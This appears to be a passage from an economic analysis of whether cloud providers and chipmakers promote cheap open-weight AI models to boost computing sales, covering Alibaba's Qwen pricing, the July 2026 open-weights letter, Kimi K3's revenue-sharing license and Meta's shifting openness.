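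On a July 30 investor call, transcribed in Statement Dog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, explained more fully how the company earns money from AI. He presented Bedrock's selection of leading models as one of its strengths and said that customers want to run AI close to their other applications and data, much of which is already on AWS. Some of the work around a model, such as further training and AI agents' use of software tools, runs mostly on ordinary processors, and the data needs storage and databases. Growth in AI therefore increases sales of Amazon's older cloud services.

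This is good evidence that AI models and cloud services are complements, since Amazon sells more of its other products whichever model a customer uses. If the "commoditize your complement" argument is right, a company in this position would host as many models as it can and encourage customers to look for cheap ones.

Amazon may not need open models to beat closed ones, because closed developers are among its largest customers for computing. Jassy told the same investors that Anthropic and OpenAI had both made multiyear commitments to use Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, on a scale of several gigawatts. These developers can afford that computing partly because they charge a markup. Jassy also said that AWS would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. With capacity short, Amazon could for now profit from cheaper models mainly by charging more for its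 computing.

### Google's small open models and closed flagship

Google has released open-weight models called Gemma since February 2024. They draw on the same research as Gemini, Google's closed flagship model, but are much smaller. The largest version of Gemma 3, released in March 2025, has 27 billion parameters, and Google designed it to run on a single AI chip. By comparison, MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters in total, according to Willison. Google's cloud also hosts models from competitors, including Meta, Mistral and Anthropic.

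The argument predicts that cloud providers will host open-weight models, but it doesn't explain as well why Google releases Gemma. A model that runs on a laptop or phone doesn't need the cloud, so giving it away does little to increase sales of cloud computing. Gemma may attract developers who later pay for Gemini or rent Google's machines, or it may take customers from other makers of small models. It is easier to explain why Google keeps its most capable models, Gemini, closed. Google is the closest real case to the cloud provider in Cournot's example that owned the whole developer and gained nothing by giving its model away.

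### The open letter of July 24, 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivaled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The news unsettled investors, and officials in Washington raised the possibility of action against Chinese AI (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). Parts of the Trump administration had considered restrictions before, including a proposed executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to PPC Land. Officials who feared slowing innovation stopped that plan and several others, but some of them had left the government by July.

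Such an order would have directly burdened cloud providers and other hosts. A week after Kimi K3 appeared, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot. In it, the companies ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", to give startups and researchers more access to computing, and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also defend distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, but accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern.

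The letter's economic claims are close to the arguments in Nadella's posts. Open weights let a business build on an advanced model without training its own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task", and reserve expensive models for the work that needs them. Customers also avoid depending on a single provider. The signatories expect open weights to increase competition in models, chips, applications and services, which would cost some of them money. But none of their requests would make it easier for a customer to leave a cloud, and wider access to computing could bring the clouds more business. Their defense of distillation also fits the "commoditize your complement" argument, because distillation helps cheaper models catch up with expensive ones. The letter's safety claims are more disputed.

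The Decoder calls the letter an "Azure play", arguing that Microsoft gains when Azure offers customers more models and when Microsoft depends less on costly models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A market divided among many developers also prevents any one of them from growing strong enough to threaten Microsoft's cloud or operating system. Microsoft would have this defensive motive even if cheaper models didn't increase its sales of computing.

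Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face, Mistral and more than 20 other companies signed the first version. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. PPC Land counted 77 signatories when it reported on Anthropic's July 27 response. A later version on Microsoft's website lists 273, including Amazon.

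| Main business | Examples among the signatories | Does the argument predict that they would sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave, DigitalOcean | Yes |
| Running models for customers | Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | Yes |
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Yes |
| Software and services that can use AI models | Box, Notion, ServiceNow, Uber | It allows it, but any buyer wants lower prices |
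| Open-weight models | Mistral, Arcee AI | Not covered, since they are defending their own product |
| Closed models | OpenAI | No, it predicts that they would refuse |
| Investment and nonprofit work | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation | Not covered |

Nvidia fits the argument at least as well as the cloud providers do. Shepard notes that wider use of open models could increase its chip sales, and Nvidia gains whether those chips go to a large cloud provider, a small host or a company's own data center. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, took care not to offend customers who develop closed models. When he shared the letter, he wrote, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models".

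OpenAI is the clearest exception to the argument, because it signed even though it earns most of its money from closed models and competition from free ones threatens its markup. A ban might have affected the open-weight models it has released, but that gives it only a small interest in the matter, and public pressure may have counted for more. Anthropic, whose business is similar, did not sign, as the argument would predict. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its sales. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban.

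Google's late signature is harder to interpret. Google sells cloud computing and has its own open models, but it also has a closed flagship model to protect, so under the argument it had reasons both to sign and to hesitate. Oracle is not among the 273 signatories, although it also rents out computing. Signing required almost nothing of these companies, so their signatures are weaker evidence than a decision to give up income from a model would be.

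## Do the price cuts on AI models fit the argument?

Price cuts are stronger evidence than signatures, but AI models have also become cheaper for reasons unrelated to cloud providers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or by about two thirds a year. Demirer and colleagues estimate a thousandfold fall in two years, so the result depends heavily on which models count as equal to GPT-4. Developers with no cloud to promote, such as DeepSeek, sell some of the cheapest models. A cloud provider's price cut therefore supports the argument only if more ordinary causes don't explain it.

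### Five causes of a lower price

In the earlier example, tokens sold for $10, of which $6 paid for computing and $4 was the model markup. Cheaper chips, cheaper electricity or a more efficient model can reduce the $6, and competition between developers can reduce the $4. A seller can also charge less than $6 for a while to win customers, then raise the price later. The last possible cause of a price cut, and the only one the argument predicts, is that a cloud provider gives up the $4 on purpose because it expects to earn more from selling computing.

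| Cause of the lower price | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | Hourly rates for machines fall too, at every cloud |
| A more efficient model | Only that model gets cheaper, or it needs fewer tokens per task |
| Competition between developers | Cuts follow a rival's cut or release, and developers without clouds make them too |
| Temporary below-cost pricing | The price is below what efficient rivals pay to run the model, and later rises |
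| A cloud giving up its markup | The model's price falls towards the cost of computing and stays there, while the cloud keeps or raises its computing prices |

A price below rivals' serving costs would show that someone is subsidizing it, but would not be enough to support the argument. A cloud that charges $5 for tokens that take $6 of computing is selling its own product, computing, at a loss and earning nothing from the model. That makes sense only if the customer also buys something else, such as storage, or pays more later. Better evidence would be a discount on tokens for customers who commit to spending a certain amount on the cloud, or an executive's statement that the company accepts lower income from models to sell computing.

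Temporary low pricing is the hardest alternative explanation to tell apart from the "commoditize your complement" argument. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a developer whose business customer gets better at adapting the developer's model with use. If this experience is valuable enough and does not carry over to rival models, the developer profits most by charging a low fee at first and earning its money from the same customer later. Such a developer wants the model to become profitable eventually, whereas a cloud provider that follows the argument wants it to stay cheap.

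### Alibaba's prices

Alibaba comes closest to doing everything the argument describes. It publishes the weights of many Qwen models, rents out the computing power to run them and designs some of its own chips. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, the company counts more than 460 released models and 3 billion downloads. Customers pay to use Qwen through Alibaba Cloud but generally pay nothing to run most of the open models in their own data centers, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). 李 (2026) writes in *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？* that Alibaba uses Qwen to increase demand for its cloud, though this is a commentator's view, not an announcement by Alibaba.

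In May 2024, Alibaba made its best-known cut, lowering the input price of Qwen-Long, a model for long documents, by 97%, from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had announced very low prices less than a week earlier, and Baidu made two of its models free on the same day as Alibaba's cut. The timing suggests competition, but all three companies also sell cloud computing, so each could hope to recover some of the lost revenue through cloud sales.

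The next large cut looks similar. Qwen3-Max was one of Alibaba's most expensive models when it came out in September 2025, costing at least $0.861 per million input tokens and $3.441 per million output tokens. Reportify's *Alibaba slashes Qwen3-Max model charges up to 50%* relays a report that Alibaba halved some of these prices that November, which set off talk of another price war.

In March 2026 Alibaba announced that from April 18 it would raise prices for AI computing products by 5% to 34% and for one file storage product by 30%, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba Cloud raises AI service prices by up to 34%* (2026). Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026) described this as a change for an industry that had been cutting prices to win market share. Yet Alibaba kept lowering the prices of its models. Cheaper computing cannot explain those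 cuts. The argument predicts this combination of cheaper models and more expensive computing, but each cut has another explanation that is at least as good.

In June, Alibaba cut the price of its flagship Qwen3.7-Max by 80% on Qoder, its programming platform, for international users between 10pm and 8am Beijing time. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours*, interprets this as an attempt to win American developers, whose working day falls mostly within those hours. Chinese customers are also asleep then, so machines may stand idle. A cloud provider with idle machines gains from renting them out at almost any price above the cost of electricity, whether or not it wants models to become commodities.

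Alibaba made a smaller cut on August 27, lowering the input price of Qwen3.8-Flash by 20% and its output price by 10%, as 每日经济新闻's *阿里云：对Qwen3.8-Flash模型模式计费单价进行下调* (2026) reported. DeepSeek had just raised its own prices, so Alibaba was under less pressure to cut prices. It may have wanted to attract DeepSeek's customers, or the model may have become cheaper to run.

The price of Qwen4-Max, which went on general sale in November, is easier to break down. EconoTimes' *Qwen4-Max Pricing in Singapore Undercuts Qwen3.8-Max by 25%* (2026) reported the difference in price per token. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reported that the average cost of a task in Alibaba's own benchmark fell by 58%, from 26.58 yuan to 11.16 yuan. If the price per token in China also fell by 25%, the new model must use about 44% fewer tokens per task,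 and this efficiency accounts for more of the saving than the price cut does. Alibaba also has to sell about 2.4 times as many tasks to take in the same revenue.

A price cut on another developer's model would be a clearer test, since Alibaba has no reason to promote that model for its own sake. In July 2026 Alibaba lowered its price for the fast mode of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to 第一财经's *阿里云：下调GLM-5.2 Fast mode模式价格* (2026). But GLM-5.2 has a permissive license, so Alibaba was mostly cutting its own charge for computing. The argument predicts lower prices for models, not for computing, which is the cloud's own product.

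Alibaba's accounts fit the argument somewhat better than its price list does. In the quarter to September 2026, its cloud and computing division made an adjusted operating profit of 8.8 billion yuan on revenue of 61 billion, while its AI labs and applications lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). A company that gave up income from models to sell computing would have accounts like these. But Alibaba blamed the growing loss on its investment in AI and the rising cost of running the Qwen app, a consumer product, not on low prices for businesses. Together the two divisions lost about 1.7 billion yuan, so the profit on computing did not yet cover the loss on AI labs and applications.

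### Which Qwen models stayed closed

For most of Qwen's history, Alibaba has given away the smaller models and sold access to the largest. 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* traces this practice to 2024. Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, the flagships of 2025, were available only through Alibaba's own services.

In the first half of 2026, Alibaba became more restrictive. It kept Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max closed, and released the weights of two less capable models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It also began charging for Qwen Code, a programming tool. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* suggests that Alibaba now cared more about revenue from its best models than about having as many users as possible.

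Then, on August 13, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model it had opened. The free version handles only text, so customers who want image processing or Alibaba's built-in tools have to use the version on Alibaba's cloud. The license also requires companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue to get permission before they sell the model as a service. Those companies include the large clouds, which are among the best able to push down the price of running it. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B came with all its features and a standard Apache 2.0 license, which has no such threshold, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba has promised to open only the smaller models in the family.

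The argument explains the free models better than the closed ones. Alibaba owns both the developer and the cloud, and in Cournot's example such a company gains nothing by giving its model away. Competition probably explains the exception in August. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3 about two weeks earlier, so customers had less reason to pay for a closed model of similar quality. The new license fits the theory of Xu and colleagues, in which a developer lets customers build on its model cheaply, then charges them once they depend on it.

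Alibaba has not been the cheapest seller either. Qwen3.8-Max launched in China at 12 yuan per million input tokens and 36 yuan per million output tokens (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). At the time, DeepSeek charged 3 yuan and 6 yuan for V4-Pro, its larger model (新见, 2026, *DeepSeek涨价，阿里抽成*). The models differ in size and quality, so computing costs account for some of the gap. But DeepSeek, which has no cloud business, charged a quarter of Alibaba's price or less, so a developer can set low prices without having cloud computing to sell.

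### Prices at Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google's largest cut came in August 2024, when it lowered the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash, its small, fast model, by more than 70%. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o mini a few weeks earlier at well below Flash's old price, so competition is again the simplest explanation. After that, each new Flash model through 2025 cost more per token than the one before. The second generation of Amazon's comparable model, Nova Lite, also cost more than the first.

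| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, after the cut | August 2024 | $0.075 | $0.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | $0.30 | $2.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Nova Lite | December 2024 | $0.06 | $0.24 |
| Nova 2 Lite | December 2025 | $0.30 | $2.50 |

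Output prices for both companies' models rose about tenfold. The newer models are much more capable, and Google kept a simpler version, Flash-Lite, at $0.10 and $0.40, so customers could still get more for the same money. But neither company acted as if its main aim were to lower model prices. Both probably charged more because customers were willing to pay for better models.

Microsoft's low prices for its MAI models fit the argument, but newcomers in any market may undercut established sellers. OpenAI's cut of about 80% on Luna was as large as most of the cloud providers' cuts, even though OpenAI earns little from renting out computing.

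Clouds do not always sell open-weight models cheaply. When Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 as a managed service in March 2025, it charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens, about two and a half times DeepSeek's own price. R1's license let Amazon host it without paying DeepSeek, so Amazon kept all the revenue left after its own costs. Customers were paying for American data centers and a supplier they already trusted. Cournot's example predicts this too, because a cloud with little competition charges more for computing when the model is free.

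Prices move more like commodity prices where many hosts compete. overfeed.news' *Qwen adjusts pricing for three models on OpenRouter* (2026) recorded six changes in the price of Qwen3.5 397B A17B, a large open model, between October 15 and November 27. The input price started at $0.55 per million tokens, fell as low as $0.39, rose to $0.60 and ended at $0.50. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, cost $0.039 on November 15 and $0.161 the next day. Several companies can host these models, so the changes probably reflect hosts joining, leaving or adjusting their prices more than a plan by Alibaba. Prices also did not fall steadily, which suggests that competition had already removed most of the markup.

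The best closed models have kept their high prices. Figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis, cited by 新见, put the average cost per task in a standard set of tests at about $0.03 for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, $0.86 for Kimi K3, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some of this hundredfold range reflects the extra computing that larger models need. But in July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that business customers were still paying Anthropic's premium prices despite complaining about the cost. If cloud providers have been trying to commoditize models, they have not yet succeeded with the ones that earn the most.

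### Prices when computing is scarce

If the argument is right, a cloud with no spare machines, as in the fixed-capacity version of Cournot's example, will charge more for computing, and customers will pay no less overall.

Computing became more expensive in 2026. Besides Alibaba's increases, Baidu announced rises of about 5% to 30% for AI computing, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba, Baidu raise AI service prices as computing demand climbs*. Liao's *Alibaba Cloud Hikes AI Computing, Storage Prices by Up to 34%* reports that on January 27 Google Cloud announced increases of up to 100% for data transfer, AI and computing infrastructure. Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of AI chips by about 15% that month, after cutting the price of some Nvidia-based machines by up to 45% in June 2025.

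The higher cost of chip components explains part of this. But Alibaba's cloud profit grew by 121% in the year to the September quarter while revenue grew by 53%, so its margin rose from about 10% to 14.5%. Either Alibaba raised prices by more than its costs rose, or it used its machines more fully. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, aims for a 20% margin by 2030.

Some model prices rose as well. Zhipu, which was badly short of computing power, raised its prices by up to 100% in February. Tencent changed how it charged for models on its platform for building AI agents, and some became more than five times as expensive. On August 16 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla calls this the first increase in the list price of an open model, although Zhipu also publishes open weights. DeepSeek did not give a reason. These increases fit a market in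 which demand grows faster than the supply of machines, but they are hard to reconcile with a simple story in which clouds keep pushing model prices down.

More efficient models can reconcile Alibaba's price cuts during the same shortage with the fixed-capacity case. In that case, the cloud charges $73.33 per job and runs 26.67 jobs. If a new model needs 44% less computing, the same machines can run up to 47.6 jobs, and the cloud earns the most by cutting its price to $55.60. It would do this purely to fill its machines. The night-time discount on Qoder works similarly, because capacity that is scarce during the Chinese working day may be plentiful at night.

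The way Alibaba rationed its chips fits the argument less well. Liao cites a report that the company was moving scarce computing towards services that sell tokens, and changing from "selling computing power to selling intelligent services". If competition had removed the markup on models, a chip would earn about the same whether Alibaba rented it out or used it to sell tokens. Alibaba's preference for selling tokens suggests that it earned more that way. Some of the extra income may come from keeping each chip in use by sharing it among many customers, and the rest from a markup on Qwen. In either case, Alibaba was treating the model as a source of income.

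In the fixed-capacity case, a cloud raises its price until demand matches what it can supply. Amazon's January increase moved its price in that direction, but Amazon still has more demand than it can meet, so its price must still be below that level. Long contracts may be one reason, because a cloud often cannot change the price until they end. Alibaba's increase, for instance, reached existing customers only when they renewed. A cloud may also limit its increases because a customer who leaves over the price of AI chips can take years of spending on storage and databases elsewhere.

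## Who pays to build open models, and can their makers keep a share of the revenue?

A cloud provider can profit from a permissively licensed open-weight model without paying to train it, so each provider would rather let another company pay for the training, which economists call a free-rider problem. This is why, in Cournot's example, a $500 model was worth building for three clouds together but not for any one of them.

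Amazon has benefited a good deal from other companies' spending on open models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) announced what was then its largest batch of new models, none of them Amazon's own. Seven came from Mistral, three from Google, two each from Alibaba, Nvidia and OpenAI, and one each from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Moonshot. Google and Alibaba had paid to train models that now bring business to a rival cloud. The six models in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) all came from Chinese developers.

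### Who has paid so far

Most of the best-known open-weight models come from four kinds of company, which expect different things in return.

| Who pays | Examples | What it can expect in return | Who benefits without paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | Nvidia | More chip sales, whichever company hosts the model | Other chipmakers |
| Cloud owners | Alibaba, Google, Microsoft | Customers who also rent its computing or buy its closed models | Other clouds |
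| Advertising companies | Meta | Cheaper AI for its own apps and less dependence on competitors' models | Clouds and rival apps |
| AI start-ups, many of them Chinese | Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax | A reputation, investors' money and customers for its own service | Every company that hosts the model |

The argument about complements can explain why chip sellers and cloud owners pay to build open models, but not why start-ups do, since the model is their main product. Yet clouds depend heavily on Chinese developers, many of which are start-ups. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

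Moonshot's history suggests that opening its models can help a start-up attract attention and raise money. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones, according to the blog Interconnected. Programmers in the United States found that these were cheap and good at writing code, and by July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was on the front page of the New York Times. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had reached only $300 million in June, but a new funding round valued it at more than $30 billion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*. Investors were in effect paying for models that clouds could then host for free, and they would eventually want a return.

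### Nvidia's models and Hugging Face

Free riders are less of a problem for Nvidia than for any cloud provider, because Nvidia sells most of the AI chips no matter which company hosts a model. If a seller of computing in Cournot's example had 90% of the market and collected the same share of the $889 gain, it would earn about $800 from a free model, enough to pay the $500 cost by itself.

Nvidia publishes open models under the name Nemotron, but the two in Amazon's 2025 batch were small, with 9 billion and 12 billion parameters. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that as late as October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one if Meta and the start-up Reflection had not just announced new models. So Nvidia had not built a leading open model, although it had the money and the motive. One possible reason is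 that OpenAI and Anthropic also need large numbers of chips, and a free model as good as theirs would hurt them.

In September 2026 Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models. The site hosts more than 3 million models, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), which quotes an analyst as saying that most businesses that test, adapt and deploy an open model do so there. The purchase fits the complement argument, because anything that makes open models easier to use should increase demand for chips. It also came as use of open models was growing quickly, with their share of the traffic that Vercel handles rising from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

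Nvidia runs the same risk that Sun ran with Java, because open models can run on other companies' chips. Meta's latest open model comes with software tuned for AMD, Apple and Intel processors as well as Nvidia's. As the owner of Hugging Face, Nvidia could make its own chips the easiest to use there, but developers might leave if they no longer thought the site was neutral.

### Kimi K3's license and the talks with the clouds

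Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 2026, at first only on its own platform, and soon had to stop accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing capacity. On July 27 it released the weights, a download of 1.56 terabytes. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most customers can't afford to run it on their own machines and will need a company to host it.

Earlier Kimi licenses asked large companies only to display the model's name. Moonshot AI's K3 license adds a condition for companies that sell "Model as a Service", which means letting outsiders run or further train a language model and control what goes into it. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million from all sources over any 12 consecutive months. A large cloud provider therefore cannot avoid the condition by hosting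 K3 through a small subsidiary. The condition also covers modified versions of K3. Any company may still use K3 internally for free.

Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud that resells models exceeds it. On July 27, OpenRouter already listed seven hosts, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A commenter on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page argued that hosts would compete little on price because they all needed Moonshot's permission. Matching prices on the first day are weak evidence of this, because the hosts hadn't had time to undercut one another and computing capacity was scarce.

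The large clouds could earn money from K3 even without a deal with Moonshot. By July 30, Microsoft's customers could use it through Fireworks AI, a smaller company that runs more than 20 open models on Foundry (TechNode, 2026). Microsoft's catalog entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, calls the service "a Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. The license does not count "mere relaying of requests to models hosted by others" as Model as a Service, so Microsoft may not have needed its own agreement. Amazon published instructions, reposted in HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, for running K3 on rented machines. A customer who does this for internal use owes Moonshot nothing, and Amazon makes its usual profit on the computing.

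In August, Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the talks, that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). The sources said Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller clouds. The companies had yet to settle the exact split, access to data and how to audit the number of tokens used. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out that the clouds would be counting the tokens that determine how much they pay.

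Politics made a deal harder. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, and officials accused the company of copying from Anthropic's Fable model and acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denied the accusations. Interconnected argued that the new license made Moonshot more vulnerable. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, had suggested that downloading free weights might legally count as receiving information, which the government may have no power to prohibit. But a revenue-sharing contract is plainly a business transaction, and the government has several ways to block such transactions.

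Amazon agreed to share revenue with Moonshot anyway. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported the agreement on September 21 and said K3 was available on Bedrock, but did not give the percentage. Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, had made a similar agreement for its own cloud. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* reported that Moonshot was still pursuing deals with other foreign clouds, but mentioned no agreement with Microsoft or Google.

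Amazon had been hosting an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, since February, when Moonshot's license did not yet require hosts to make a deal with the company. It could have offered only that model and free ones from other developers. Its decision to pay for K3 suggests that a cloud provider will give up part of the revenue for a better model, even when free ones are available.

### How the license restores a markup

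In the earlier example of tokens that cost $6 in computing, competition between hosts removed the developer's markup. If every host instead owes the developer 30% of its revenue, each host keeps 70 cents of every dollar and loses money at any price below $8.57. Competition then lowers the price only to $8.57, of which the developer receives $2.57. The developer would have to take 40% to bring the price back up to the closed model's $10.

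A cloud can also earn more by sharing revenue with an open model's developer than by offering a closed model. In Cournot's example, if a single cloud sets the total price and gives the developer 30% of the revenue, its most profitable price is $64.29. Customers then run 35.71 jobs, the cloud earns $893 and the developer earns $689. The cloud earns $707 less than it would with a free model, but $182 more than when the developer sets its own price. The developer earns almost as much as before because only one company sets the price, which removes most of the double markup. If many clouds compete, the price settles at $28.57 and the developer earns $612, whereas it would earn nothing from a free model.

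This also eases the free-rider problem, since each host pays in proportion to what it sells. But the developer can get a large share only if its model is clearly better than the best free one. The amount it receives from a fixed percentage of revenue also shrinks as computing gets cheaper and prices fall. If the computing in the first example cost $3 instead of $6, the price could fall to $4.29 and the developer would get $1.29, even though the model cost just as much to train.

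Other developers have adopted similar terms, including Alibaba for its largest open Qwen model. Lambert doubts that such licenses will be enforced strictly, since no court has tested them, and expects many companies to ignore them. Ignoring them is riskier for Amazon than for a small host, because Amazon has more to lose in a lawsuit.

### Meta closes its models and partly reopens them

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and through 2025 it let anyone download its Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that this did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. But a court filing that became public in March 2025 showed that some companies that hosted Llama models shared the resulting revenue with Meta.

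On April 8, 2026, Meta introduced the model Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Customers could use it only through Meta's own apps and a paid service for developers. Zuckerberg's argument no longer fully applied, because free copies of Muse Spark would have competed with the service Meta was now trying to sell.

Meta began to open its models again in August with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer. It carries the permissive Apache 2.0 license (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In October Meta released a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, under "limited commercial terms" (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Lambert reports that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate license to deploy it, and sees this as a way to set up revenue sharing.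 The threshold is 12 times as high as Moonshot's, so more small hosts are exempt.

A few days earlier, Meta had announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Lambert thinks the open model is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had already released version 1.3. So Meta now gives away a large model only when it has a better one to sell, and even then it asks the biggest users to negotiate.

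At launch, companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI sold access to Muse Spark Open by the token, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered the weights for download. Customers of those three clouds can therefore rent machines and run the model themselves, in which case the clouds earn money from the computing but no markup on the model.

### Why a developer might make its next model less open

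Xu and colleagues give a reason for such reversals that has nothing to do with clouds. Their theory covers two periods. A developer sells the use of its model to a deployer, a company that adapts the model and builds it into a product for end users. In the first period the developer has no competitor. It chooses a high or low fee per unit of use and a level of openness, η, which covers weights, documentation, tools and license terms. The deployer then decides how much work, Q, to put into adapting the model. This work costs

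c × Q² / (1 + η)

where c is a constant, so openness makes the work cheaper. Better adaptation attracts more use, and the theory sets the amount of use equal to Q.

In the second period a competitor arrives with a low fee, and the deployer can switch. The first developer's openness now works against it, because published tools and methods make the competitor's model easier to adapt too. They divide the cost of adapting it by 1 + η. But the deployer has also learned things that help only with the first model, and this experience divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ, where k measures the strength of the learning. If the first developer matches the low fee, the deployer stays as long as

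k × Q ≥ η

The developer chooses among three strategies. With *Harvest*, it opens the model fully and charges the high fee until the customer leaves. With *Defend*, it also charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the customer. With *Dominate*, it charges the low fee from the start. The customer then uses the model more and learns more about it, so the developer can be fairly open without losing the customer.

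In one of the paper's illustrations, openness can go up to 1.5 and the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5. The formulas give these results for three values of k:

| Learning (k) | Most profitable strategy | First-period fee | Openness | First-period use | Developer's total revenue | Does the customer stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 7.81 | No |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.92 | Yes |
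| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14 | 9.00 | Yes |

When k passes about 0.19, the developer cuts openness by almost four fifths. It becomes much more open again only when k passes about 0.24.

These comparisons are between markets with weaker and stronger learning, so they don't predict what one developer will do over time. But learning can become stronger from one generation of models to the next, for example when customers move from asking simple questions to building agents around a particular model. A developer that had followed Harvest would then have a reason to make its next model less open. It could not take back the old one, which is why the theory assumes that openness cannot fall between the two periods. After Meta made Muse Spark a closed model, people could still use the Llama weights they had downloaded. A cloud provider that relies on free models therefore risks losing access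 to new ones while the ones it already has go out of date.

Meta's policy changes look roughly like this, but its decision to start selling access explains them at least as well. Xu and colleagues themselves caution that differences in quality or marketing can produce the same pattern of fees and customer loyalty.

Under the theory, laws that require openness can also leave customers worse off. If k is 0.25 and a law requires full openness, the developer can no longer keep the customer, so it switches from Dominate to Harvest and raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period use falls from 5.14 to 3.13, even though the model has become easier to adapt. Customers gain in the second period, when the competitor's model is also easier to adapt, but this gain does not always make up for the earlier loss.

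In this theory, the developer hosts its own model and charges the deployer directly, as Alibaba does with Qwen, and no cloud sells computing. If other companies could host the same weights without paying the developer, a deployer would avoid the high fee in Harvest by using one of them. A developer could charge a high fee for a fully open model only under a license like K3's, which makes other hosts pay too.

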